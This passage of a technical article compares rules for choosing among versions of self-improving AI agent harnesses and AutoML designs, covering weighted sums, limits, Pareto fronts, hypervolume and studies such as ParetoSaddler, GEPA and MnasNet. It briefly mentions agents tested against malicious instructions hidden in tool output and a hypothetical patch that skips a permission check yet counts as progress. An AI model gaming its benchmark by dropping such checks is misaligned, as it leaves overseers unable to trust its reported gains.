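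Weights are easier to defend if they are based on prices, because a designer can estimate what a failed task costs but can't look up whether accuracy deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose waiting costs $30 an hour. A then costs $1.75 more per task than B, with $1 from model usage and $0.75 from waiting. A also fails seven fewer times per 100 tasks, so it is the better choice if a failure costs more than $25, and B is better if a failure costs less.

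C doesn't win at any price. Imagine sending 30% of tasks to A and 70% to B, chosen at random. The averages would be

- accuracy: 0.3 × 66% + 0.7 × 59% = 61.1%, against 61% for C
- time: 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 60 = 87 seconds, against 95
- cost: 0.3 × $1.60 + 0.7 × $0.60 = $0.90, against $0.95

The 30/70 mixture of A and B is better than C on every term of the formula, so it scores higher under any positive weights. Its score is a weighted average of A's and B's scores, so at least one of them must score as high as the mixture. A or B therefore always scores higher than C, even though C is the only candidate that improves on the incumbent in all three respects. A product of powers fails in the same way, because its logarithm is a weighted sum and the same mixture is better than C on the logarithms too.

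If only the averages matter and the operator can run two versions side by side, losing C does no harm, because the mixture is better. But a mixture doesn't work for a system that continues from a single version. It also doesn't work for a user who needs every answer within two minutes, since three tasks in ten would take 150 seconds.

The same thing happens on any front that bulges away from the ideal point. Suppose two costs, both to be kept low, trade off along a quarter of a circle, from (1, 0) through (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 1). With equal weights, either end scores 0.5, lower than the middle's 0.71, so the weighted sum favours the ends. Changing the weights only changes which end scores best. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend towards such extreme solutions, which makes them risky when the designer doesn't know the shape of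 the front in advance. *SURF* (2026) tested this curve and a similar one with evenly spaced weights, and the weighted sum found only the two endpoints of each.

On the same two curves, *SURF* found 16 different points with another rule, the Tchebycheff score. This rule measures how far a version falls short of the best known value for each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps the largest result. The lowest score wins. With SICA's scales and weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, C wins with 0.035, ahead of the incumbent (0.042), A (0.045), B (0.049) and D (0.050). A weighted sum with the same weights picks B.

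Because only the worst shortfall counts, B gets no credit for being the cheapest. The score also depends on which other versions exist. If the system found a version that solved 75% of tasks but took 280 seconds, A would overtake C, even though neither had changed.

Yu and colleagues chose the Tchebycheff score for their harnesses partly because weighted sums miss these regions. Their results don't show that missing them matters much in practice. On their secure-coding benchmarks, changes that made programs work more often generally made them more secure too, so the front was narrow and a weighted sum would have missed little of it. They think the Tchebycheff score helps mainly by consistently favoring changes that improve whichever objective lags behind. Their full system did better than a weighted sum, but they attribute the margin to the scoring rule and other design features together.

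### Limits and how they drift

A designer who sets a limit of 120 seconds and then takes the most accurate version gets C, because the limit excludes A and D. A constraint can select versions that a weighted sum cannot because it has no exchange rate between accuracy and time. Saving time below 120 seconds doesn't improve a version's ranking, so B's speed doesn't help it, and no gain in accuracy can make up for exceeding the limit. This suits a real deadline, but if the designer picked 120 only because it was a round number, the limit would reject a version that solved 90% of tasks in 121 seconds for no good reason.

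*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) uses constraints to control a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes. The system tests each rewrite on three development tasks and two held-out tasks, scored from 0 to 1. It rejects the rewrite if the average score on either set falls by more than 0.03 or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times the incumbent's. If the gain is above 0.3, the system holds the rewrite for a person to review, since a jump that large may mean something is wrong with the test. Applied to the five versions, the limits on accuracy and cost would let B and C through and reject A and D, which cost 1.6 and 1.7 times as much as the incumbent.

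Ganesan reports applying these rules to only one change that the system derived itself. After reviewing 16 of its own runs, the system wrote four pieces of advice, such as listing the approaches that earlier runs had tried before starting a new search. With this advice, the agent scored 0.944 instead of 0.927 on the development tasks, and it scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks with or without the advice. But it ran more experiments with the advice, and testing cost $5.50, compared with $2.72 for the incumbent. The system rejected the change because the cost ratio was 2.02.

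SICA's formula would have led to the same decision. It requires a gain of 2.8 points of accuracy to offset the extra 56 cents per task, and the gain was at most 1.7 points. Ganesan considers the choice a policy question for a person to decide and notes that, with one run per task, the gain is within noise.

Limits measured against the incumbent can compound. If each new version may cost up to 1.5 times as much as the one before it, five accepted changes can raise the cost of a task from $1.00 to $7.59. Similarly, a rule that allows accuracy to fall by three points at each step allows it to fall by 15 points in five steps. The Infinity Machine's limits have not compounded, because it rejected the only change it had derived.

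A fixed reference limits how far repeated changes can worsen a measure. If the original version costs $1.00 and the limit is 1.5 times that, no sequence of changes can take the cost above $1.50. For accuracy, the designer can require every candidate to stay within three points of the best version accepted so far. That version needs to be retested first, because its recorded score is probably too high.

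The drawback is that a fixed limit eventually stops all spending, even on changes that are well worth the money. Someone then has to decide whether to raise the limit. That seems better than letting it rise automatically, because a person has to look at the total before approving more. A designer can also use both kinds of limit, one relative to the incumbent to catch sudden jumps and one relative to the original to bound the total.

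A weighted score with fixed weights and scales cannot drift in this way, because each accepted version has to raise the same number. But it sets no minimum accuracy, so under SICA's formula, a long series of accepted changes could trade away accuracy for speed and savings, as long as each change raised the score. Adding such a minimum would prevent this.

### Putting one objective first

A strict priority order compares versions on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If accuracy comes first, no saving in time or money can make up for even the smallest loss of accuracy. Among the five versions, this rule picks A, and it would still pick A if B solved 65.9% of tasks for a cent.

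When measurements are noisy, two versions rarely tie exactly on a large benchmark, so chance differences in the first objective decide most comparisons. Treating small differences as ties can reduce this problem, but it can also make the system cycle through the same versions. Suppose differences of up to three points count as ties, and the system prefers the cheaper of two tied versions. The incumbent solves 64% of tasks at $3.00. The system replaces it with a version that solves 62% at $2.00, then replaces that with one that solves 60% at $1.00. If the first version is proposed again, it is four points ahead, so the system switches back to it.

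A fixed reference also helps here. If every version within three points of the best known accuracy counts as tied, the system chooses the version with 62% accuracy and a cost of $2.00, and keeps it.

A weighted sum can approximate a priority order if the weight on the second objective is small. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents with a main reward from 0 to 1 for how well the answer matches the correct one, and a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful documents along the way. A completely correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, but the bonus can reverse the order of two answers whose main rewards differ by less than 0.25. For example, an answer worth 0.6 with the full bonus scores 0.85, more than an answer worth 0.8 with no bonus.

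To imitate a strict order exactly, the whole bonus must be smaller than the smallest possible difference in the main objective. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with pass-or-fail results, that difference is 0.01. A bonus of up to 0.009 for low cost would never outweigh a single solved task and would still break every tie.

### Whether one number can suffice

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, disagree about whether one number can express everything a designer wants. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They argue that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case,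 and argue that solutions to special cases usually don't generalise, but a solution to the general reward problem would cover them too.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that several rewards are the general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss parts of the front and that no single number can represent some preferences, including strict priority orders. The claim about priority orders holds when objectives can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, but not for a finite benchmark, as the example of 100 tasks shows.

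In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, and that the learner adds up over time, possibly giving later rewards less weight. They prove that such a reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum of those objectives. Except in trivial cases, it therefore cannot reproduce rankings that use strict priorities, set limits, or judge a version by its worst objective.

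The theorem requires the reward to rank every possible behaviour correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen behaviour the best, a suitable reward nearly always exists. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because learning programs seldom find the best behaviour and need to compare imperfect ones. A self-improving system also compares imperfect behaviours.

But an acceptance rule, unlike this kind of reward, can wait until all the tests are finished and then calculate any function of the averages, including the worst shortfall or a score that drops to zero when average resource use exceeds a limit. The theorem applies when the system scores each step separately and adds up the results, so it doesn't prevent a designer from giving each version a single score after testing.

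In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out five conditions that preferences must satisfy for a single cumulative reward to express them. One of them, independence, requires that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option doesn't change the preference. A limit on an average violates independence, so a single cumulative reward can't express it.

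Suppose the average cost may not exceed $1.00 a task. A version that solves 62% of tasks at $1.00 a task is then preferable to one that solves 80% at $1.50, which is over the limit. But if half the tasks go to a third version, which solves 50% at $0.20, the first version's mixture averages 56% at $0.60 and the second's averages 65% at $0.85. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the second version is now preferable.

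A defender of single rewards can argue that the reversal shows the limit is a crude substitute for a penalty on time. If the 80% version is worth the time it takes for half of the tasks, it is odd to call it unacceptable for all of them. That is a fair criticism of a 120-second limit chosen because it is a round number. It is less convincing for a department with a fixed budget, which cannot spend more however good the results are. Bowling and colleagues show what someone has to accept in order to use one reward, without saying which preferences people ought to have.

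Vamplew and colleagues also make two practical arguments, which matter more to a designer than the theorems. First, preferences change, and a system that has learned from only one combined reward has no basis for adapting when they do. Second, people need explanations, and a combined score can show that a candidate lost but not whether it lost on accuracy, time or cost. For a similar reason, Yu and colleagues treat whether a program works and whether it is secure as separate objectives during the search, even though they judge the final harness mainly by the share of runs that achieve both. The model proposing changes can use the separate results to identify which property failed.

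A designer can satisfy both arguments and still decide with one number by storing the measurements and calculating the score from them. Suppose a system tested A for use at a keyboard and recorded only its score of 0.665. If the operator later wants an agent for overnight work, the system has to test A again. If it had recorded 66%, 150 seconds and $1.60, it could apply the new weights immediately and find that A scores highest. To use A, it must also have kept the code.

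## Keeping several trade-offs open

A system can delay choosing between A, B and C by keeping every version that is on the Pareto front until the operator knows the intended use. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) contrasts this with fixing the preferences before the search starts, and with interactive methods, in which a person refines the preferences during the search.

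The stored set is a Pareto archive. The system compares each new candidate with every version in the archive. If a stored version dominates the candidate, the system rejects it. Otherwise, the system adds the candidate and removes any version that the candidate dominates. In the earlier example, accepting D first led the system to reject C. With an archive, C replaces both D and the incumbent, and the archive ends up holding A, B and C regardless of the order in which the five versions arrive.

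Ruling out dominated versions works only if the measurements are accurate. A lucky score can make a worse version appear to dominate a better one, so it is safer to stop building on dominated versions but keep their code.

### Sorting by dominance, then by spacing

An archive may grow too large for the system to build on every version in it. A well-known way to thin it comes from genetic algorithms, which keep a population of solutions and make new ones by altering and combining them. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, which keeps the population at a fixed size N and repeats five steps.

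1. Make N new candidates and pool them with the N existing versions.
2. Sort the pool into fronts. Versions that nothing in the pool dominates form the first front. Set them aside, and the versions that nothing remaining dominates form the second, and so on.
3. Fill the next population one front at a time, until a front has more members than there are places left.
4. From that front, keep the members with the most space around them.
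5. Choose parents by drawing two versions at random and taking the one from the better front or, if they share a front, the one with more space.

Existing versions compete with the new candidates, so the population doesn't lose a good version just because its offspring are worse. In the five-version example, the incumbent and D form the second front, since neither dominates the other.

The measure of space is the crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front, takes the gap between a version's two neighbours, and divides it by the full range of that objective. It then adds up the results:

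crowding distance = Σ (next higher value − next lower value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The best and worst versions on any objective get an infinite crowding distance, so NSGA-II keeps them if there is room. If we ignore time and add a new version, E, that solves 62% of tasks for $1.05, the front runs from B through C and E to A. C's crowding distance is 3/7 + 0.45/1.00 = 0.88, and E's is 5/7 + 0.65/1.00 = 1.36. With room for three versions, NSGA-II keeps A, B and E and drops C.

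Protecting the ends also protects an agent that gives up immediately. It solves nothing but uses almost no resources, so no version dominates it, and because it uses the fewest resources, it gets an infinite crowding distance. Requiring a minimum accuracy would exclude it. Deb and colleagues also give a modified definition of dominance that takes constraints into account.

NSGA-II has to test N candidates in every round. Testing 100 coding agents on 60 tasks each, at $1 per task, would cost $6,000 a round. The agent systems described below make one to three candidates at a time and don't need to thin their archives.

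### How much a front covers

Hypervolume measures a whole front with one number. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines it as the size of the region the front dominates, bounded by a reference point the designer chooses. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

The objectives in this example are accuracy and cost, and the reference point is 50% accuracy at $2. B covers accuracies from 50% to 59% at any cost from $0.60 to $2, an area of 9 × 1.40 = 12.6. C extends the region to 61% for costs above $0.95, which adds 2 × 1.05 = 2.1. A extends it to 66% for costs above $1.60, which adds 5 × 0.40 = 2.0. The total area is 16.7.

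A version's own contribution is the area that would disappear without it. Without C, A would still cover the strip from 59% to 61% at costs above $1.60, so C alone adds 2 × 0.65 = 1.3. A alone adds 2.0, and B alone adds 3.15. A rule that accepts any candidate increasing the hypervolume would therefore keep C, even though no weighted sum can pick it.

*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains that a set of versions that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. But the versions' relative contributions to the hypervolume depend on the reference point. Moving it from $2 to $4 raises A's contribution from 2.0 to 12.0 and leaves B's and C's unchanged. Moving it to $1.50 reduces A's contribution to zero. A designer who ranks versions by contribution has to choose the reference point as carefully as a set of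 weights.

### Why dominance separates fewer candidates

Dominance becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, give the basic calculation. If two versions are equally likely to be better on each of m independent objectives, one of them wins on all m with probability 1/2ᵐ. Since either could be the winner, the chance that one dominates the other is

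2 × 1/2ᵐ = 1/2ᵐ⁻¹

If the objectives are independent, the chance that one of two random solutions dominates the other is one in two for two objectives, one in four for three and one in 512 for ten. On artificial test problems, Allmendinger and colleagues drew random sets of ten solutions and counted those that no other member of the set dominated. The share was about 30% with two objectives, 50% with three and more than 90% with six. Dominance is more common when objectives improve together and rarer when they conflict.

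Measurement noise makes this worse for a rule that accepts any candidate its parent doesn't dominate. Suppose a patch has no effect, and chance alone decides whether it looks better or worse than its parent on each objective. The rule rejects the patch only if the patch looks worse on every objective. If the errors are independent, the rule would accept it 75% of the time with two objectives and 98% of the time with six.

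Crowding distance can also treat an isolated solution as crowded. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) gives an example with four objectives scored from 0 to 200. Two solutions score about 100, 100, 0 and 200, two score about 0, 200, 100 and 100, and a fifth scores exactly 100 on everything. The fifth is far from the others, differing from each by about 100 on two objectives. But on each objective its score falls between a 99 and a 101, so its crowding distance is only 0.08, and NSGA-II would drop it first.

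This can't happen with two objectives, because sorting a front by one objective also sorts it by the other, in reverse. Zheng and Doerr prove that with three or more objectives, NSGA-II can miss a fixed fraction of the front for an exponentially long time, even on a very simple problem and with a population several times the size of the front. They point to alternatives such as NSGA-III, which spreads solutions around a set of reference points, and SMS-EMOA, which uses hypervolume. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) instead fixes the crowding distance.

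Another response is to rank the versions within a front by favouring some objectives. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) warns that doing this throughout a search may cause it to miss solutions that people would have preferred. Reducing the number of objectives is often simpler, for example by making memory a constraint.

### Picking one version from the front

Even three objectives can leave many configurations on the Pareto front. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) assigned language models to the roles in a workflow and measured quality, cost and delay. The front contained 11 configurations on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, and 29 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

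An operator who knows the price of a failed task can apply it to the stored measurements. Several methods try to do without this price. *Does Preference Always Help?* (2019) describes the most popular choice as knee points, where a small further gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. C is not a knee because each extra point of accuracy costs 17.5 cents going from B to C but only 13 cents going from C to A.

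Other methods use distances. They imagine an ideal version with the best value found for each objective, here 66% and $0.60, and rescale the objectives so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the front. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) lists choosing the version at the shortest straight-line distance from the ideal, and choosing the one that covers the most hypervolume by itself. *Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (2017) adds up the shortfalls instead, so a large relative gain on one objective outweighs a small loss on another. A method called TOPSIS, which *A Multi-Objective Capacity-Constrained Optimization of Corn Planting Scheduling* (2025) uses to pick a planting schedule, also considers the distance from an imaginary worst version. Its score is

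distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from ideal)

The table applies these methods to A, B and C on accuracy and cost.

| Method | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from ideal (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | C |
| Sum of shortfalls (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | A or B |
| TOPSIS score (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | A or B |
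| Own hypervolume, reference 50% and $2 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 11.6 | B |
| Own hypervolume, reference 50% and $4 | 38.4 | 30.6 | 33.6 | A |

Each version wins under at least one method. The rescaling implicitly weights the measures, treating seven points of accuracy as worth a dollar only because A and B happen to differ by those amounts. These methods can produce a shortlist, but someone still has to decide what a failure costs.

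A designer can also choose from the front by applying constraints and then a priority order. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent that plans trips. For each request, the agent makes one ordinary attempt, then two rounds of three attempts, each aimed at improving one objective: how well the plan meets the request, how soundly the agent uses its tools, or how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output. The system discards attempts that score below the first one on the task or on safety, then ranks the rest by tool use, then safety, then the task.

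With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attempts with the best task scores averaged 0.668 on the task and 0.499 on risk, while the safest averaged 0.497 and 0.129. The rule's choices averaged 0.585 and 0.400. All three selections came from the same searches, so changing the preference required no new runs. A search guided by an equally weighted sum, with the same rule for the final choice, scored 0.546 and 0.391, slightly safer but worse at the task.

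In a separate test with the model Gemma, the full system raised the share of attempts with valid tool use by 35.9 percentage points, compared with 26.1 without the archive. The archive made little difference to the task score, which rose by 0.096 with it and 0.087 without it. MOAE starts over with each request, so these results concern the search for a single answer, not lasting changes to an agent.

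### Different rules for exploring and deploying

Qian and colleagues' ParetoSaddler makes lasting changes to an agent's harness. It applies one rule to decide which harnesses to keep developing and another to decide which to deploy. If every patch had to save money, the system would reject a fix for runs that end too soon, and later patches could not build on it to bring the cost back down.

In each iteration, the current harness attempts three training tasks three times each. A separate language model reads the logs, diagnoses failures and wasted effort, and writes a patch. The patched harness then attempts the same tasks three times each. If it passes a statistical test, the system tests it on a larger development set and makes it available as a parent. It stays available even if another harness dominates it. The system may consider the preference between quality and cost when choosing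 the next parent, but uses it to eliminate candidates only at the end.

The test is a Bayesian bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on a few particular runs by repeatedly giving them different random weights. The three weights for a task always add up to one, and each applies to both the quality and the cost of its run. For example, a task on which a harness scored 17%, 100% and 100% has an average of 72%. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it counts as 50%, and with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 it counts as 92%. After weighting the runs, the system averages over the tasks and compares quality Q and cost C:

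ΔQ = Q(candidate) − Q(parent)

ΔC = [C(candidate) − C(parent)] / C(parent)

The draw supports the candidate if

(ΔQ > 0 and ΔC ≤ ε_C) or (ΔC < 0 and ΔQ ≥ −ε_Q)

The system makes 10,000 draws and promotes the candidate if at least 70% support it. Qian and colleagues set ε_Q to 0.1, so a cheaper candidate may lose up to ten points of quality. They set ε_C to infinity, so a gain in quality counts no matter how much it raises the cost.

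This is a lenient test, and 70% support doesn't mean a 70% chance that the patch helps. A patch with no effect would, on average, be supported by up to three quarters of the draws, because a draw counts as support if the patch does better on either quality or cost. The weights also vary only the runs, not the tasks, so the test can't show whether three other tasks would have given a different result, which has to be checked on the development set.

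The test still caught some misleading averages. One candidate cut the average cost on its three tasks by 7.2% and lost 5.6 points of quality, which was within the allowance. Nearly all the saving came from one task, where quality fell by 44 points. Only 55% of the draws supported the candidate, so the system rejected it. When Qian and colleagues later tried it on the development set, it scored 2.8 points lower than its parent and cost 10.7% more.

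### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Qian and colleagues tested the final harnesses on kinds of work that the search had not used. ClawMark simulates office work, and its test set had 22 tasks in e-commerce, journalism and law. GAIA2 places agents in simulated environments that change while the agents work, and its test set had 300 tasks. In the table, ± gives the standard deviation over three repeats of the test.

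| Harness | ClawMark quality | ClawMark cost | GAIA2 quality | GAIA2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.86% ± 2.29 | $1.17 ± 0.17 | 56.22% ± 1.07 | $0.78 ± 0.08 |
| AutoSaddler, quality only | 73.86% ± 3.54 | $1.24 ± 0.04 | 57.33% ± 0.67 | $0.61 ± 0.03 |
| Meta-Harness, best quality on its front | 73.25% ± 5.88 | $1.06 ± 0.06 | 54.33% ± 2.03 | $0.83 ± 0.04 |
| ParetoSaddler, best quality on its front | 81.35% ± 3.11 | $1.01 ± 0.02 | 62.89% ± 2.14 | $0.45 ± 0.02 |
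| ParetoSaddler, lowest cost on its front | 79.60% ± 2.43 | $0.92 ± 0.08 | 62.11% ± 2.46 | $0.47 ± 0.00 |
| ParetoSaddler, told to minimise cost | 75.16% ± 2.44 | $0.82 ± 0.07 | 56.11% ± 1.71 | $0.44 ± 0.01 |

ParetoSaddler's best-quality harness had higher quality and lower cost than the original on both benchmarks. Keeping a front cannot fully explain this, because Meta-Harness, an earlier optimiser, also drew its parents from a front and had a larger testing budget. Meta-Harness tested every proposal on all the search tasks, so it tried only eight proposals on ClawMark and 15 on GAIA2, while ParetoSaddler tried 17 and 25.

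More surprisingly, ParetoSaddler also beat AutoSaddler, the quality-only system it builds on. One reason may be that a small set of tasks often leaves no room for better quality. In one GAIA2 iteration, the parent succeeded in all nine runs. The patch made it read shorter versions of emails and look up contacts in batches, and the average cost fell from $0.82 to $0.49, again with nine successes. A rule that required better quality would have rejected the patch. On the development set, the patch raised quality from 54.4% to 55.9% and lowered cost from $0.64 to $0.54.

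The GAIA2 results also show that a measured front can change on test data. The search identified one harness as the best in quality and another as the lowest in cost, but on the test set the first was also two cents cheaper than the second. The harness from the search set to minimise cost was another cent cheaper but scored nearly seven points lower.

To examine the promotion rule, Qian and colleagues repeated the cost-minimising search on ClawMark with a rule that promoted only candidates that reduced cost. The new rule promoted three candidates, whereas the original rule had promoted 11 and led to a better result on the test set. The two searches had reached a similar cost when the original rule promoted a patch that raised quality on its three tasks from 83.7% to 87.6% but also raised cost by 10.5%. Later patches built on the patched harness and brought the cost below the level where the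 other search had stalled. Qian and colleagues think the original search would probably have stalled too without this patch, but they did not rerun it with only that patch removed.

When the search ran each task once instead of three times, its best-quality harness scored 75.71% instead of 81.35% and cost $0.97 a task. The three-run search also used more computing, which may explain some of its advantage. Replacing the bootstrap with a comparison of averages produced a harness that scored 76.53% and cost $1.15 a task.

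The spreads in the table come from repeating the test on a finished harness, so they don't show how much the outcome would change if the whole search ran again. Each ablation compares single searches on ClawMark, with 22 test tasks. Qian and colleagues repeated the full search once, on GAIA2, and its best-quality harness scored 62.22% at $0.44, close to the first result. The gains on GAIA2 are therefore better supported than the explanations based on ClawMark.

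Qian and colleagues did not measure safety, and they warn against treating the gains as evidence of it. If a patch saved money by skipping a check on whether the agent had permission to act, and the benchmark didn't test for that, the patch would count as progress under the promotion rule.

### Fronts over individual tasks

A front can also treat each task as a separate objective. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this to improve the prompts of systems built on language models. It scores each version on every validation task and records which versions have the best score on each task, including ties. It excludes any version that another dominates across the tasks, then picks a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that version has the best score.

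Suppose version P solves tasks 1 to 6 out of eight, Q solves tasks 1 to 5, and R solves only tasks 7 and 8. P dominates Q because it solves every task Q solves and one more, so GEPA doesn't use Q as a parent. R has the lowest average but remains eligible because it is the only version that solves tasks 7 and 8. GEPA picks P as the parent three-quarters of the time and R the rest of the time. *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out that the exclusion affects only the choice of parents. Q stays in the pool, and at the end GEPA returns the version with the best average.

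A front over accuracy and cost keeps different versions from GEPA's front, which ignores cost. It would drop R unless R were cheaper than the others. It would keep B from the earlier example because B is cheap, whereas GEPA would drop B if A solved every task that B did. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which applied GEPA to whole harnesses as well as prompts, notes that GEPA can preserve access to specialists that an average score would hide.

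Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's selection rule with two alternatives on four benchmarks, using the model Qwen3 8B. GEPA's rule raised the mean score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always building on the version with the best average and 5.11 for keeping the best four versions. In one search that always used the best version, the first change helped, but the system used the rest of its budget trying unsuccessfully to refine it.

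With so many objectives, a weak version can stay on the front by luck. If it has a 5% chance of solving each of 20 tasks that no other version has solved, it has a 64% chance of solving at least one. Choosing parents in proportion to the number of tasks they lead reduces this problem, because a version that leads on only one task is seldom picked. GEPA selects parents by their own scores, not by how well their descendants perform.

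Since GEPA returns a single version, a specialist helps only if its skill reaches a descendant that also does well elsewhere. GEPA can try to produce such a descendant by combining prompts for different parts of the system from separate lines of descent. Across six benchmarks, this raised the average gain with GPT-4.1 Mini from 12.19 to 13.33 points but lowered it with Qwen3 8B from 9.62 to 7.17. Agrawal and colleagues had given both models the same settings, and they attribute the difference to when the merging happened and how much of the budget it used.

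## How automated machine learning trades accuracy against speed and size

Automated machine learning is software that makes design decisions engineers would otherwise make by hand. Hyperparameter optimisation chooses settings such as the learning rate, and neural architecture search chooses a network's structure, such as the number and width of its layers. In both, a search program proposes a design, trains a model with it, scores the model on held-back data and uses the score to choose the next design.

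Training a network can take days, so researchers in automated machine learning learned to limit testing long before coding agents were benchmarked. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) surveys two families of methods for pursuing several objectives at once: evolutionary algorithms such as NSGA-II, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose what to try next.

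### Accuracy and latency in MnasNet

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, searched for image classifiers that would run quickly on a phone. A small neural network called the controller writes out a design as a series of choices. The system trains the design for five passes over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and times it on a Pixel 1 phone. It then calculates

reward = accuracy × (latency / target)ʷ

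where latency is the time the phone takes to classify one image and the target is 75 milliseconds. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller so that it proposes high-reward designs more often.

Tan and colleagues had observed that doubling the latency usually raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, for example from 70% to 73.5%. They chose w so that two designs related in this way would earn the same reward. If one has accuracy a and latency l, and the other has 1.05a and 2l, then

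1.05a × (2l / target)ʷ = a × (l / target)ʷ

1.05 × 2ʷ = 1

w = −ln 1.05 / ln 2 ≈ −0.07

This exponent reflects the trade-off between accuracy and speed that networks could achieve in 2018, not how much accuracy phone users would give up for speed. It gives designs along the front nearly equal rewards, which suits a search meant to find several trade-offs for a person to choose from, but it would be a poor rule for making that choice.

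They also tried a stricter version, with w = 0 for designs that meet the target and w = −1 for slower ones. A design then earns nothing extra for running faster than the 75-millisecond target, and one that takes twice the target loses half its reward. The table applies both versions to the final accuracies of five networks. MobileNetV2 is a hand-designed network, and NASNet-A came from an earlier automated search that did not take speed into account.

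| Network | Accuracy | Latency | Soft reward | Hard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 75 ms | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2% | 78 ms | 0.750 | 0.723 |
| MnasNet-A2 | 75.6% | 84 ms | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| MnasNet-A3 | 76.7% | 103 ms | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| NASNet-A | 74.0% | 183 ms | 0.695 | 0.303 |

The three MnasNet models receive almost the same soft reward. Under the hard version, A2 scores below MobileNetV2, although it is 3.6 points more accurate and only nine milliseconds over the target. When Tan and colleagues ran searches with both versions, the hard-reward search concentrated on fast designs that avoided the penalty. The soft-reward search sampled most heavily around 75 milliseconds but also tried designs below 40 and above 110.

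The search tried about 8,000 designs in 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips and fully trained only 15 of those designs on ImageNet. A1 was 2.3 times as fast as NASNet-A and 1.2 points more accurate, a record for phones at the time. The new reward accounts for only part of the improvement. When Tan and colleagues used it with NASNet's old range of possible designs, it moved the search along the existing trade-off, cutting latency from 183 to 100 milliseconds but also lowering accuracy from 74.0% to 72.0%. Speed and accuracy both improved only when they also let different parts of the network use different kinds of layer.

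### Why measured latency replaced operation counts

Earlier searches estimated speed by counting the multiplications and additions a network performs. This count is easy to compute and is the same on every machine, but it can rank networks' speeds incorrectly. NASNet-A needs 564 million of these operations per image and MobileNetV1 needs 575 million, yet on the phone NASNet-A takes 183 milliseconds and MobileNetV1 takes 113. A search that minimised operations would therefore select NASNet-A, even though it takes 62% longer.

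Counting a network's operations leaves out the time a chip spends moving data to and from memory, and how well each operation suits the chip's circuits. *Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) searched for the best network on several kinds of hardware. The search chose only filters three pixels wide for a programmable chip whose circuits matched that size, but used larger filters in more than half the operations for an Intel processor. *LLMForge* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for small language models, where searches for four kinds of hardware produced visibly different designs.

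A measured latency is still specific to a workload. In *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), a search for small language models measured latency as the time to generate 8,000 tokens on an Nvidia A100 chip, with one request at a time. A different design might be faster under heavy load, as with the servers in *InferenceBench*.

### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each test takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far, and uses it to predict an untried design's score and how uncertain that prediction is. A common rule is to test the design with the highest expected improvement next. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a design would beat the best score so far, counting any outcome that falls short as zero.

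Suppose lower scores are better and the best so far is 0.36. One design will almost certainly score 0.35, so its expected improvement is 0.01. Another is equally likely to score 0.25 or 0.55. Its average of 0.40 is worse than the current best, but it has a 50% chance of improving the score by 0.11, so its expected improvement is 0.055. Under the rule, the system tests the second design, because it can discard a bad result and loses only one experiment.

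With several objectives, the system needs some way of deciding what counts as an improvement. Knowles (2006), in *ParEGO*, drew new random weights for each experiment. Hakanen and Knowles (2017), in *On using decision maker preferences with ParEGO*, describe the steps:

1. Test 11n − 1 designs spread across the possible settings, where n is the number of settings. Ten settings require 109 tests.
2. Draw random weights and use them to give every tested design a Tchebycheff score, plus a small multiple of the weighted sum.
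3. Fit the model to these scores and find the design with the highest expected improvement.
4. Test that design and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

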